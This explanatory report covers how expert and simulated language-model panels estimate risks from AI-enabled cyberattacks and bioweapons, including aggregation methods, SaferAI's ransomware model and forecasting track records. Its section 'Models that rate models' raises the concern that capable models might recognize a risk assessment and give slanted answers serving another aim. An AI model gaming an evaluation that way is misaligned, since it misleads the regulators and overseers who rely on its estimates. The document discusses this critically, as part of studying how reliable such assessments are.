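The IDEA protocol tries to reduce overconfidence with a four-part question. A researcher who wanted to know how many British hospitals will suffer a serious cyberattack next year would ask each expert for:

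1. the lowest plausible number;
2. the highest plausible number;
3. a best guess;
4. how confident the expert is, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true number lies between the lowest and the highest.

Experts give their extreme estimates before their best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. They also choose their own confidence level because many people find it hard to produce a range that matches a level someone else has set.

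Experts may have different levels of confidence in their ranges, such as 60 or 95 percent, so the analyst rescales the ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 percent, and the expert is 60 percent confident that the true value lies between 10 and 50 percent. To convert this to a 90 percent range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end becomes 20 − 10 × 1.5 = 5 percent, and the upper end 20 + 30 × 1.5 = 65 percent.

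This rule is simple enough to explain to a panel, but it probably stretches ranges too little. If an expert's beliefs follow a bell curve, a 90 percent range is almost twice as wide as a 60 percent range, but the rule makes it only one and a half times as wide. Hemming and colleagues use the stretched ranges mainly to help the panel compare answers, and invite experts to correct any that misrepresent their views.

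The four-part question comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010), which tested it on specialists in health and ecology. Across three studies, the experts' 80 percent ranges contained the truth 68 percent of the time, which is still overconfident but much better than in most earlier research. In the two studies that compared question formats, the four-part question seemed to reduce overconfidence more than a three-part question that fixed the confidence level in advance. But those studies had only 58 participants, and the margin of error ranges from a negligible benefit to a very large one.

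Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth part when experts are estimating the probability of a single event, such as a particular hospital closing next year. Otherwise, an expert who put the chance between 5 and 20 percent would also have to say how likely that range is to be right, which few people can answer sensibly.

### How the formula changes the answer

Suppose three experts put the chance of a successful attack at 1, 10 and 50 percent. The mean is 20.3 percent and the median is 10 percent.

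A third method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three experts' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives their geometric mean, about 0.104. As a probability, this is 0.104/1.104, or 9.4 percent.

Changing one expert's answer shows what each method is sensitive to:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
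|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

The mean of the experts' estimates hardly changes when the lowest falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, but the geometric mean of odds falls by three quarters. If one expert answered zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others answered. The median doesn't change in either case. This limits the effect of careless answers, but also of a high estimate from an expert who has good reason to be alarmed.

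The best formula depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the three understands the attack correctly and the regulator doesn't know which, the mean is the right choice, because it gives each expert's view a one-in-three chance of being correct. If all three are reading the same evidence with some error, averaging the odds makes more sense.

The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. If a test result doubles every expert's odds, the geometric mean gives 17.2 percent whether the analyst combines the estimates before or after the update. The arithmetic mean gives 33.8 percent if the analyst combines them before the update and 28.9 percent if the analyst combines them afterward.

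Combining ranges raises a similar problem. Most users of the IDEA protocol average the lower ends, the best guesses and the upper ends separately. If one expert's range is 1 to 5 percent and another's is 50 to 60 percent, the averaged range is 25.5 to 32.5 percent. That range is narrow, which suggests confidence, but it doesn't overlap with either expert's range. The alternative is to fit a probability curve to each expert's answers and average the curves, which preserves both views. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that this method did better in two large comparisons based on past elicitations, but recommend averaging the ranges for now because it is fast and panelists understand it.

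### Weighting experts by test questions

All these formulas treat experts equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, thought that experts' influence should depend on their performance. In Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, experts answer the real questions along with test questions from their field to which only the researchers know the answers.

For each question, an expert gives a low value that they think the true answer has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers 20 test questions, about 1 true answer should fall in the lowest range, 9 in each of the two middle ranges, and 1 in the highest.

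The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance as the expert being scored. An expert whose four intervals contain 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true answers scores about 0.62. An expert whose intervals contain 5 each scores about 0.00014, because the 90 percent ranges contain the truth half the time, as in the research that Haran cites.

Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The product is the expert's weight. Narrow ranges rarely make up for bad calibration, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, and one or two experts often get most of it.

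The strongest evidence for weighting comes from a 2017 analysis by Abigail Colson and Cooke of 33 studies that used the model. They used 80 percent of each study's test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check the results. Combinations using these weights scored better than equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies, which would be very unlikely if weighting made no difference.

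However, the comparison used Cooke's own score, which rewards both calibration and narrow ranges. On the questions held back for checking, the weighted combinations were roughly twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. A regulator who mainly fears surprises might prefer the wider ranges that equal weighting produces.

In 2008, Robert Clemen found no significant advantage in weighting experts by their performance on test questions. He removed one question at a time, set the weights using the remaining questions, and used those weights to predict the answer to the removed one. Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against weighting. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight for predicting that same question.

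Weighting is harder to apply to AI because good test questions are scarce. Researchers could ask security specialists about last year's ransom payments, but knowing those figures well may not make someone better at judging what a future AI model would let criminals do. The AI risk models below weight every expert equally.

### From a benchmark to a probability

AI developers regularly test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, but benchmark scores do not measure risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, asked experts to translate benchmark scores into estimates of risk. The study used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.

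The experts considered a criminal group that attacks large companies. They estimated the chance that the group would succeed at one step, creating malicious software. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25 percent without AI. The researchers showed the experts five puzzles of increasing difficulty and asked, for each one, what the chance would be if it were the hardest puzzle the group's AI model could solve.

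Nine of the 20 invited experts attended the two-hour online workshop. The researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, and two others left after an hour, so the estimates for the three hardest puzzles came from five people. The experts worked in two groups. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

The published estimates give these averages after discussion:

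| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time raised the chance from 25 percent to 30–35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65 percent.

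For the hardest puzzle, three people answered 70 or 75 percent and two answered 38 percent. The average, 58 percent, and the geometric mean of odds, 59 percent, both fall between the two groups and don't describe anyone's opinion. The median is 70 percent, but it would have been 38 percent if just one of the three had agreed with the other two.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, so success at puzzles is weak evidence of success in a company's network. More testing on similar puzzles would not settle this dispute. Murray and colleagues recommend experiments that directly measure how much better people do a realistic task with AI than without it.

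The discussions seem to have brought estimates closer together within each group but widened the gap between the groups. On the fourth puzzle, group A's estimates ranged from 40 to 60 percent before the discussion and from 55 to 60 percent afterward. Group B's two estimates went from 35 and 32 percent to 33 percent each. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. The researchers had split the panel to keep the discussions manageable, but as a result neither group had to answer the other's best argument.

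Discussion helped clear up confusion. On the easiest puzzle, one expert's estimate fell from 75 to 30 percent, which accounts for most of the drop in the panel's average from 35 to 28 percent. But five minutes was not enough to settle what the question meant. Participants wanted to know how well the company defends itself and how much time the criminals have, and some apparently made different assumptions. Some also felt pressure to raise their estimates each time because the puzzles kept getting harder.

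### Nine experts and one ransomware model

In December 2025, SaferAI, the research organization behind the pilot, published a much larger exercise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers used estimates from a language model for the other eight.

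The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The ransomware model has ten quantities that AI might change. The researchers left out steps that succeed at least 85 percent of the time without AI, since AI could not raise those chances much. The experts estimated each quantity for five levels of AI ability, giving four numbers for each of the 50 questions, or 200 numbers per person. They then met online for a discussion led by superforecasters and answered every question again.

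To combine the experts' answers, the researchers fitted a probability curve to each answer and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. Each run picked one expert, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's curves, and multiplied the values to get a yearly loss. Together, the runs produced a distribution of possible yearly losses.

Calculating a total for each expert before averaging across experts can change the estimate. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave both the number of attacks and the damage per attack unchanged, and another thinks it will multiply each by ten. Averaging each quantity first multiplies total damage by 5.5 × 5.5, or about 30. Calculating each expert's total first gives multipliers of 1 and 100, which average 50.5. The second method accounts for the fact that someone who expects AI to help criminals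 in one way often expects it to help them in others.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the reason is that a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, but a number of attackers has no such limit.

The high answers raised the mean estimate of the increase in losses above at least three quarters of the simulated values. A reader who saw only the mean would get a much more alarming picture than most of the simulation supports. But discarding the high values would be a mistake, because a regulator may need to prepare for a small chance of enormous losses.

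Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. A low correlation may indicate overconfidence, but an expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to give an unusual estimate with a narrow range.

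Some answers suggest fatigue or confusion. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave a value a third as large. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. With only nine experts, a few such answers can noticeably change the result. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

The panel was small partly because the work took weeks and partly because few people know both cybersecurity and AI well. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered both necessary. They suggested that superforecasters might fill some of the gap, but doubted whether generalists could judge how much a specific AI ability would help with a specific step of an attack.

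### Errors along the chain

Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a true chance of 30 percent, so the whole attack has about a 0.24 percent chance of success. If experts overestimate every step by a factor of 1.5, the calculated chance is 1.8 percent, more than seven times the true figure.

Errors partly cancel if some estimates are too high and others too low. If each of the five estimates is typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 2.5. If the errors all go in the same direction, the product will be off by a factor of about 7.6. So if an expert's direct guess about the whole attack would be off by a factor of five, splitting the attack into steps improves the estimate when the errors are independent and makes it worse when they are shared. Shared errors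 are quite likely here, because an expert who underestimates AI in general will probably underestimate its help with every step.

The outcomes of the steps may also be correlated. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and always complete both steps of an attack, while the other half always fail at both. Each step succeeds 50 percent of the time, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 25 percent. But the true chance that an attack succeeds is 50 percent, because the same gangs succeed at both steps.

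Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts for the chance of each step, assuming the attacker has completed the previous one. In the example, the experts would then put the second step at 100 percent and get the right answer. But the models do not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although an easier crime will probably attract more criminals.

Modeling every connection would require much more guesswork. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five quantities has 10 pairs that might be connected, while a model with ten has 45. Workshop participants doubted that the extra detail is worthwhile when the data are so poor, because it can give "a false sense of accuracy". A total based on 50 careful answers looks more scientific than one person's guess, even though each answer may also be a guess.

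The attack models also assume that defenders do not respond. If hospitals install better backups as attacks increase, a model that holds their defenses fixed will overestimate the damage. Jackson and colleagues describe a kind of model that includes defenses explicitly, but someone has to estimate the defenses too.

### Biological risk

Elicitation on biological weapons faces the same difficulties with even less data. Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to know both AI and biology than both AI and cybersecurity, because AI has less in common with biology. They cite work by Luca Righetti that starts from a hypothetical experiment in which AI enables an extra 10 percent of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti then asks how much this would raise the probability that a lone terrorist starts an epidemic.

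For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute put related questions to a larger panel of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. This estimate rose to 1.5 percent assuming AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell to 0.4 percent with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

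A government can use the answers to compare the danger with the benefit of a particular remedy. But the experts estimated the whole risk rather than each step of an attack, so the figures don't show which steps they thought AI would make easier.

It would take a very long time to find out whether the estimates are right. If the true chance of such an epidemic is 0.3 percent a year, the probability of a decade without one is 97 percent. If the chance is 1.5 percent a year, the probability is still 86 percent. Ten years without one would therefore do little to show which figure was closer, even though one is five times the other.

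### Checking the models without a catastrophe

Jackson and colleagues consider this lack of outcomes to be one of the field's main problems. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but AI risk models are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. Three of the SaferAI researchers, including Murray, helped write the workshop paper, so its criticisms of their approach come partly from people who want it to succeed.

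Researchers can test parts of a model sooner. If experts predict that AI will double the share of beginners who complete a hacking task, researchers can give AI to a randomly chosen half of a group of beginners and compare the results. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such experiments, so that nobody can adjust them afterward. An accurate prediction would support the estimate for that step but would not show that the researchers had chosen the right steps.

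Researchers have tested whether expert review catches false probabilities. They took a set of 12 probabilities, replaced three with false values, invented reasons for those values, and sent the set to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging but very limited evidence, since the test involved one reviewer and three errors. It also does not show that the reviewer would notice a mistake that most specialists share.

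Another check is to build several models on different assumptions and compare their conclusions. Two models may produce very different estimates of yearly damage but both show that offline backups would prevent more of it than staff training. A hospital regulator can then act on the ranking without trusting either estimate. Matching results are less reassuring if both models were built from the same experts' judgments or the same baseline figures.

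How accurate a model needs to be also depends on the decision. Workshop participants noted that many current models probably give a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A regulator has a reason to act if the lower bound is above its limit, but if the bound is below the limit, unmodeled attacks could still push the total risk over it.

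## Language models as stand-ins for expert panels

SaferAI's human experts covered only one of its nine attack scenarios, ransomware against small companies. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own account of the project, reports that this scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. At the same rate, the other eight would have cost another $80,000, and most of the specialists the researchers approached did not take part even in the first. Established industries spend far more on such work. For a 1990 study of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities.

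Estimates about AI also go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 percent of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later the same year, solved 55 percent. Their experts had already estimated the risk for several levels of AI ability, so a stronger model does not always require a new panel. But ransom payments and criminals' methods change too, and data more than a year old may no longer describe them. Some researchers have therefore tried simulated panels, which use a language model's answers in place of human experts'.

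### A Delphi study without people

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave a language model every role in a Delphi study, including the facilitator's. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers write five personas: a defender with ten years in a security operations center, an engineer who takes malicious software apart, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona goes to a separate run of the same model.
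2. Each run receives the question and the evidence, and returns an estimate with written reasons.
3. Another run acts as mediator. It receives the anonymous answers and writes a neutral summary of their spread and of the main arguments for higher and lower values, without recommending a number.
4. Each panelist receives the summary and revises or confirms its estimate. The panel's answer is the mean of the final estimates.

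In the paper's notation, an answer is M(Q, E, π, F), the output of model M given question Q, evidence E, persona π and feedback F from the previous round. The first round has no feedback, and M, Q and E are the same for every expert. Apart from random variation in the model's output, the experts differ only in their short persona descriptions.

In a later version of the paper, Lorenz and Fritz put SaferAI's ransomware questions to language-model panels. GPT-5.1 took about 11 minutes and cost $11, and Claude Opus 4.1 took as long and cost $76. Researchers can also clear a model's memory, which they can't do with people. This lets them keep earlier answers from influencing later ones, or remove one piece of evidence and ask again to see how much it mattered.

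### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true chance that a gang will break into a given hospital, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on numbers they could check. They took the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents. They then repeated the test with the agents' names and descriptions removed.

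| Benchmark | Hidden scores | Correlation with true scores, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Claude Opus 4.1 | Correlation without names or descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 30 (10 agents, 3 kinds of task) | 0.92 | 0.94 | about 0.82 |
| Cybench | 16 | 0.87 | 0.95 | near zero or negative |
| CyberGym | 12 | above 0.94 | above 0.94 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The BountyBench result is less impressive than it looks because nearly every agent scores close to zero at detecting flaws and much higher at patching them. Averaging the other agents' scores on the same kind of task is therefore enough to give a correlation of 0.79. On the other two benchmarks, the panels had a very weak baseline to beat, the average of the remaining scores. Hiding a high score lowers that average and hiding a low one raises it, so its correlation with the hidden scores is always exactly −1.

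The panels' improvement when they received descriptions is better evidence, provided the models had not memorized the scores. Lorenz and Fritz checked this for Cybench, which came out before the models' training data ended. When asked to recall the scores without any evidence, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4. With the evidence, the errors were 4.5 and 4.9 points, so memory alone doesn't explain the results.

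But these tests mostly show that a language model can rank AI agents. One simulated panelist placed GPT-4o below Claude 4.5 Sonnet and above o3-mini, then chose a score in between. Estimating whether a gang will get into a hospital's network takes knowledge of gangs and hospitals, which the tests do not cover. Lorenz and Fritz treat passing the tests as necessary for a panel to be fit for use, though a panel that passes may still be wrong about real attacks.

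### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's pilot study on malicious software, which had split its experts into two groups. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. In their abstract, Lorenz and Fritz describe this as a simulated panel agreeing more closely with a human panel than the human panels agreed with each other.

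GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5.0 points, less than the 16.6 points between the two human groups, but those groups were tiny. The same figures imply that GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points from group B. Group B doubted that success at puzzles carries over to real networks, and the comparison gives no reason to think group B was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was further from group A than GPT-5.1 was, at 12.8 points. The paper places the simulated estimates within the range of human judgments, but one simulated panel gave 82 percent for the hardest puzzle, and no human had gone above 75 percent.

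Murray and colleagues made a larger comparison in December 2025. They had used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas for the other eight scenarios, and they also ran it on the ransomware scenario. They used a single round of questions because a second had not significantly improved the estimates in early trials. The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and differed by at most 15 percent. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70 percent.

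Such gaps multiply when the estimates are combined. If the simulated panel's estimates of the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack are each 70 percent lower than the human experts', its total is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent of theirs. In practice, the human experts' answers in some cases implied an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's.

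The simulated answers also varied less between panelists, and they were sometimes inconsistent. Some simulated panelists estimated a smaller effect for an AI that could solve a harder task, although the prompt specified that it could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, but the simulated panel showed no such pattern.

In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated panel's answers even implied that the AI of 2025 would reduce the damage from attacks. One reason it gave was that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but part of the reduction came from ranges that were too narrow. Murray and colleagues fit quantities with a curve whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the most likely ransom without AI is $1 million and the range is $0.5 million to $10 million, the mean is $2.4 million.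 If a simulated panelist keeps the $1 million for the case with AI but gives a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the mean falls to $1 million. AI then appears to cut ransoms by more than half, even though the best guess has not changed.

The choice of language model can matter more than the choice between people and machines. These are the second-round medians for the ransomware scenario from the later version of Lorenz and Fritz, assuming an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks, with the two medians multiplied in the last row:

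| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

A regulator who used GPT-5.1 would expect somewhat fewer attacks than the human experts did, and one who used Claude Opus 4.1 would expect 13 times as many. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same company as Opus, gave lower quantities than the experts for this scenario, although with different prompts. Because the models differ from the experts in different directions and by different amounts, no standard correction would turn simulated estimates into human ones.

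The written reasons don't explain the gap either. Both simulated panels mentioned the same limits on the number of gangs, such as police action and a saturated market, but their estimates still differed widely. The presence or absence of 11 kinds of reasoning explained only another 1.8 percent of the variation in estimates across all the answers. Mario Fritz co-wrote both papers, so this comparison is not fully independent of the SaferAI project.

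### Five experts or one

Regulators consult several experts because the average of several informed judgments is usually better than one. A simulated panel also provides several judgments, which often resemble human ones, and the model behind it has processed more text than anyone could read. If it costs a hundredth as much as a human panel or less, a regulator should use it instead and spend the savings on something else, but only if the simulated experts make different mistakes from one another, resembling human experts is a sign of accuracy, written sources contain what the experts know, and the model's answers about AI are not slanted.

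The value of averaging depends on how closely the panelists' errors are related. If panelists are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, averaging k of them is as good as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With invented correlations of 0.3 for human experts and 0.8 for simulated personas, nine experts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, five personas to about 1.2, and a thousand personas to only about 1.25. A large simulated panel may therefore be little better than a small one.

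The personas seem to matter little. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five with the same "superforecaster", the estimates in the pilot comparison moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. They credited the panels' calibration mainly to the Delphi structure, but both versions used it, so the comparison can't show whether it helped. The estimates may have come from what the underlying model had learned.

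Simulated panelists can misread a question in the same way, as happened with one of the ransomware questions. The worksheet stated that 30 percent of victims pay and that their average payment is $550,000. The researchers wanted the average payment among victims who pay, but the wording could also mean the average over all successful attacks, which is 0.3 × $550,000, or $165,000. The human experts used the intended meaning, but in each simulated panel, four of the five panelists started from $165,000.

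Feedback then made the Claude Opus panel's results worse. The mediator's summary included a mean of $254,000 and a note that one expert's estimate was notably higher. That panelist, the only one with the intended reading, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, citing its position as "an outlier on the high side". The GPT-5.1 panelist in the same position kept its estimate. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, all ten panelists started within 6 percent of $550,000, so the original wording was partly responsible.

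This kind of conformity may be common. About half of the simulated panelists' written reasons mentioned the panel's average or feedback, compared with 0.6 percent of the human experts' reasons. The humans may have written less about what influenced them, but the difference is very large.

Using models from several companies should help with mistakes that only one of them makes, but it will not help with mistakes they share. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Llama, Claude and Gemini with senior and specialist security professionals on 18 questions. The models broadly followed the experts' pattern of higher and lower ratings, but their average ratings were consistently lower, so averaging across the five models would not have removed the gap.

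### Agreement and accuracy

The same study concludes that language models "systematically underestimate risk". This conclusion assumes that the human ratings are correct, but security professionals might rate risks too highly because they spend their days dealing with attacks. The difference between the human and model ratings shows that at least one set is wrong, but not which one.

Agreement is just as hard to interpret. Language models learn from reports and articles that security experts wrote, so if the profession overestimates how much AI helps criminals, a model will probably reproduce the mistake. Agreement between the experts and the model would then reflect their shared error. Lorenz and Fritz count agreement with human panels as supporting evidence but do not treat disagreement as disqualifying, so this part of their validation is hard to fail. A better test would be to have the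 human and model panels predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it.

### Experience that nobody has written down

A language model can use what security experts know only if somebody wrote it down, and much of that knowledge never reaches the public. Murray and colleagues point out that criminals publish very little, and mostly about attacks that succeeded, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. A specialist who has spent years helping hospitals recover from attacks may know how many attacks failed, and that staff had switched off the backups because they slowed the system down.

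Personas can hide this limitation. GPT-5.1's written reasons referred to the expert's role or background about 19 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1's about 10 percent, while the human experts' never did. But the defender's ten years in an operations center come from a line in the prompt, not from experience with real attacks. Copying real people has not worked well either. Lorenz and Fritz cite a 2024 study by Mueller and colleagues that tried and failed to make "digital twins" of particular experts.

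One approach is to interview specialists and give the language model their notes. Jackson and colleagues describe AutoElicit, a system in which experts explain what they know in ordinary language and a language model turns it into probability estimates for a statistical model. Its developers tested it on structured problems such as classifying patients, which are much better defined than the steps of a future cyberattack.

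A model may also give new information the wrong weight. Lorenz and Fritz asked a simulated panel how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level by 2300 if warming is high, then asked again after adding a few years of recent measurements. The median estimate fell from 1,178 to 941 millimeters, although the new measurements matched the earlier trend within their margins of error. They present this as a demonstration that panels can take in new evidence, but do not claim that a drop of a fifth was the right response.

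### Models that rate models

Jackson and colleagues warn of "epistemic circularity" in using a language model to estimate the risks of language models. They worry that more capable models could recognize a risk assessment and give answers that serve some other aim. Conflicts of interest are also possible, since a company that wants to release a model could train it, or choose the prompts, to produce reassuring estimates.

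The results so far do not look like a simple bias in AI's favor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated lower quantities than the human experts, but Claude Opus 4.1 estimated much higher ones. The five models that rated security scenarios too low by the experts' standards came from five different developers and were not rating their own products. This is weak reassurance, because a developer has more reason to influence the answers once regulators start relying on them.

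A regulator can reduce conflicts of interest by not using a company's own model to assess that company. Lorenz and Fritz found that GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download, predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. However, the two open-weight models came out after the benchmarks, so they may have learned some of the scores in training. Human experts have conflicts of interest too, but can disclose them and answer questions about them.

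### Drafts, extensions and checks

Most developers of simulated panels do not propose replacing human experts. Lorenz and Fritz suggest that people estimate the most important quantities in a risk model and language models estimate the rest, or that researchers use a simulated panel to update an earlier human study. Murray and colleagues call their use of simulated experts experimental, but think the results can help set priorities. They also argue that a language model only has to match human forecasters to be useful, because it is much faster and cheaper. That is right, but the model has to match them on the quantities that most affect the total, where the gaps have been largest.

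A simulated first draft still needs human review. In the SaferAI project, one cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who start from a finished risk model may stay close to its numbers. Experts could avoid this by writing down their own estimates before they see the draft.

A simulated panel may be most useful before the human panel meets. For about $11, researchers can find and rewrite ambiguous questions, such as one about ransoms that had two meanings. People misread questions too, as two experts in SaferAI's pilot did. Researchers can also run several models and reserve the experts' time for the questions on which the models disagree most, such as whether AI would bring the number of ransomware gangs to 27 or 175. This would miss any error that all the models share, so the experts should also answer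 some of the other questions.

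## How accurate expert forecasts about AI have been

Lorenz and Fritz judged simulated panels partly by how closely they matched human experts, which is a good test only if the experts are usually right. Researchers can now check many expert forecasts about AI benchmarks, company revenue and mathematics against what happened. They cannot do this for forecasts of the chance that AI kills most of humanity. A regulator who needs that probability has to decide how much a good record on benchmarks is a reason to trust experts' estimates of it.

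### Scoring a forecast

A common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25.

Suppose the true chance that an AI agent closes a hospital's emergency department next year is 20 percent, and three experts put it at 20, 5 and 0 percent:

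| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score over many such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

On a single question, the expert who answered zero has an 80 percent chance of scoring better than the other two. The best-informed expert reliably scores best only over many questions. Under this scoring method, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

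Few questions about catastrophes have known answers. Suppose one expert puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and another puts it at 0.4 percent. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score them. If it survives, one expert will have given that outcome a 97 percent chance and the other 99.6 percent. These forecasts are so close that even in 2100 a regulator would have almost no reason to prefer either expert.

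### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those two figures are close to the real medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accuracy and for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and then again after reading another team's reasons.

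The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the experts' claim to knowledge about the future rested on their understanding of the subject, and the superforecasters' on their record of accuracy over short periods. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap, and Rosenberg and colleagues later set up an adversarial collaboration to find out why.

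By the time the institute published the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On the four that concerned AI benchmarks, both groups had expected much slower progress:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
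| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6 percent gets a Brier score of 0.84, and the other group's forecast of 2.3 percent gets 0.95. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

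Forecasters made the opposite error about green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected more than superforecasters from both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about the AI benchmarks but less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on the benchmarks may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm for new technology as well as knowledge.

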